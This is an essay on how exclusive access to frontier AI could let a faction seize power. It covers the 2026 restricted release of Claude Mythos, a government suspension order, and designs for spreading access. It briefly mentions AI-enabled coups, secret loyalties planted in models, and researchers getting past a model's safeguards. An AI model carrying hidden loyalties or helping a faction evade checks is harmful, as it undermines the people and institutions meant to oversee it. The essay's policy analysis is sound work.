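Even a well-guarded model can give its users an enormous advantage if nobody else has a comparable one. Executives or officials with exclusive access could use it to find flaws in a grid's software, mislead the grid's keyholders and plan how to get around people likely to object. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent parties.

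With access to the most capable AI, a grid company could find the flaws in its controllers before an intruder did, an auditor could search a rival model's training data for signs of a secret loyalty, and a legislature could work out what a proposed emergency law would let a president do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes removing a democracy's checks and balances as a long struggle between a leader and opponents. A leader who had powerful AI and could deny it to those opponents would gain a big advantage at every step.

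Attackers still have advantages over defenders who have comparable AI. An intruder can get in through a single flaw that the defenders failed to fix, and advice from an AI cannot physically stop an armed vehicle. But without comparable AI, defenders may not even understand the threat.

### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

If one developer is six months ahead of another and both work at the same steady speed, the gap between them stays at six months of progress.

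Now suppose each developer's models help build the next ones, so that the developer's research speed doubles every six months. The follower reaches each stage six months after the leader. The table shows progress in months of work at the original speed.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 18 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
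| 24 | 90 | 42 | 48 |

The follower stays six months behind, but the gap in capability grows eightfold in a year and a half. The real gap could be smaller, because followers can copy published methods or hire the leader's staff. It could also be larger if the leader keeps its best models for its own research.

Doubling every six months is only an illustration, but progress has sped up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. A few months already make a large difference in hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 generation in June 2026, and by September the UK's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-6 Astra, which can break into the Zero Energy network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into.

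### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of restricted access so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

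Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Access then widened, with one sharp interruption.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
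|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and a few Glasswing partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both new models for all customers after a US government order |
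| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| By late November | Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, and the public can use Fable 5.2 |

The June expansion added more organisations from the industries most relevant to sole control. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names power, water and communications among them, and estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The price also fell, from $25 per million units of input text for Mythos Preview to $8 for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

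### What the defenders gained

Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

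Some of this gain probably came from the money and attention rather than the model. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but noted that spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of curl's flaws already.

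Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many other developers to have a similar model within six to 12 months. A head start helps a grid company only if the repairs reach its substations before attackers get such a model.

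### What stayed in one company's hands

Until the flaws were fixed, knowing about them was a source of power. In May Anthropic knew of 455 serious flaws that it had reported but not seen fixed, and another 827 that it had confirmed but not yet reported. The total of 1,282 is an upper estimate, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Nobody appears to have misused the list, but a faction inside Anthropic or a thief could have.

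Anthropic also decided who could defend themselves first. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that German banks were consulting authorities about the risks soon after the announcement. The launch partners included a large American bank but no German one. Choosing the makers of widely used software was reasonable, since their fixes protect everyone who uses it, but nobody outside the company had to approve the list.

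Project Glasswing gave 200 partners use of Mythos Preview but little control over it. They used the model through servers that Anthropic could switch off, and held no copies of their own. For the purpose of sole control, the 200 partners therefore count as one holder, much as 12 copies of a model count as one party.

Access to the most capable AI can disappear quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a US government order in June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

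The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners during the dispute. One government had restricted the newest models of two competing companies within two weeks.

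The officials gave national security as their reason, and nothing suggests a plan to seize power. But a faction within a government could use the same kind of order to deny its opponents the best AI while keeping it for itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a power to block models that covers only four listed risks and includes protection against political favouritism. Such limits would make an improper order easier to challenge in court, though the defenders might be without the model until the court ruled.

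### Misuse by many or control by few

Giving independent organisations their own copies would prevent anyone from cutting them all off, but each additional copy could be stolen or misused. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance per year of siding with a faction and a 1% chance of letting criminals get the model, and the chances are independent.

| Independent holders | All side with the faction | At least one lets criminals in |
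|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 39% |
| 200 | Almost zero | 87% |

As more holders gain access to the most capable AI, the first few additions provide nearly all the protection against a faction, while the danger of misuse keeps growing. This favours giving unrestricted models to a handful of independent holders and a version with safeguards to everyone else. Finding independent holders is hard, since one government may be able to give orders to all of them.

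### One project, several developers, a network or open weights

The main proposals for organising AI development differ in whom they stop.

| Design | A developer's executives | A head of government | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Yes, unless they run it | No | Mostly |
| One international project | Yes, unless they run it | Partly | Mostly |
| Several developers in one country | Yes, if none is far ahead | Weakly | Partly |
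| A network of laboratories in several countries | Yes, if the network keeps up | Yes, if laboratories keep their own copies | Partly |
| Open weights | Yes, if the open models are good enough | Yes, if opponents have enough computers | No |

In a national project, one government would build the most capable AI and forbid companies to compete with it. Guards would have fewer sites to protect, and no domestic rival would push the project to skip safety tests. But whoever captured the project would face no comparable AI at home. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single project, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Spies could also still steal from a centralised project, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did when he passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. A national AI project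 might similarly push other countries to steal its technology or race to build their own.

An international project could require, say, five of seven governments to approve each major use of its models. No single leader could then use the models legitimately, although the country that housed the computers might seize them. Governments would also have to agree to join. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. If a major power stayed out of the AI project, the project would still be in a race with that country.

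The United States now has something close to competition between several developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Executives who tried to misuse their company's model would therefore face rivals with similar AI, unless progress turned a lead of a few months into a much larger gap.

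Competition gives each company a reason to hurry, and each additional company is another target for thieves. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 23%. The events of June 2026 also suggest that competing companies are a weak check on the government that regulates them all.

In his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a network of public or non-profit laboratories in several democracies that would work on defences against dangerous AI. If one laboratory failed or a government misused it, the others could respond. No single government could give orders to every laboratory, which addresses the main weakness of competition within the United States.

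The network would need enough money and computing power to keep up with the companies, or it would be defending against AI much better than its own. Sharing its strongest models among laboratories would make theft easier, and if all the laboratories ran the same model, they would all be exposed to its flaws. Keeping the models separate would be safer but more expensive. Governments might disagree about when to use the defences, and an attack could be over before they decided.

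Anyone can download and run a model with open weights. No company or government can switch off every copy, so a grid company would keep its AI during a dispute like the one in June. Researchers anywhere can also examine the weights for hidden behaviour. But users can remove the safeguards, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot recall the model.

Open weights also equalise power less than they appear to. A faction running a million copies of a model would still have a large advantage over a water utility that could afford to run only ten. And if the best open model stays six months behind the best private one, the gap in capability can still grow rapidly, as in the earlier calculation.

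Governments could combine these designs. A few developers in different countries could hold the strongest models, while a public network checks them and develops defences. Developers could release the weights of older models once defenders had repaired the flaws those models can find. This would not stop all misuse, and it depends on defenders repairing flaws much faster than they did in spring 2026.

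### Whether slowing down spreads power

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a proposed American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and a slower pace of progress overall. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

Such a wait could greatly reduce a leader's advantage. Suppose a developer takes three months to build each model, and each model doubles the developer's research speed. After a year, it would have built four models and would work 16 times as fast. If each model had to wait another three months before helping with research, the developer would complete only two cycles in the year and work four times as fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)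 quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who objects that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan.

A wait does not by itself give anyone else access. The developer's staff could still use the new model for other work, such as planning or looking for flaws in other people's software. Blocking a public release has the same weakness, because the company may keep using the model internally. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by requiring risk assessments before internal use and giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Also giving legislators and infrastructure defenders access during the wait would do more to prevent one group from getting far ahead.

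Critics say that rules of this kind would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and would concentrate power in the companies that ask for them. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made this charge after Amodei's September essay. He called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said they could slow down without anyone's permission. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that large developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not.

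The cost argument has some merit. If testing costs $30 million, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 30% at a challenger with $100 million. Amodei's June proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would spare small developers until they become serious rivals to the leaders. Public funding would remove much of this barrier without weakening the tests.

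Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn of a different kind of capture, in which companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This would be more likely if evaluators depended on a company's fees. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A legislature could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting the fees from developers and choosing the evaluators itself.

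A faction could also capture the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan covers control of AI at length but omits any control of the officials who could shut it off. A regulator that can block one company's model and approve another's can decide which company gets ahead. That power would be harder to misuse if the regulator had to publish its reasons, courts reviewed its decisions quickly, and officials whom the president cannot dismiss had to approve them.

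Anthropic's position faces a related objection. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", partly because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. If Anthropic won that race by a wide margin, its executives would have the kind of exclusive access that Forethought warns about, whatever their intentions. Amodei accepts that leading speeds up the field, but argues that a leader can influence other companies towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company can also do this from second place.

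Anthropic has given up some of its lead by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. This narrows the gap with its American rivals, which reduces concentration if they are at least as careful. It also narrows the gap with China. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American developers waited six weeks and China did not, the Americans would lose about 12% to 23% of that lead.
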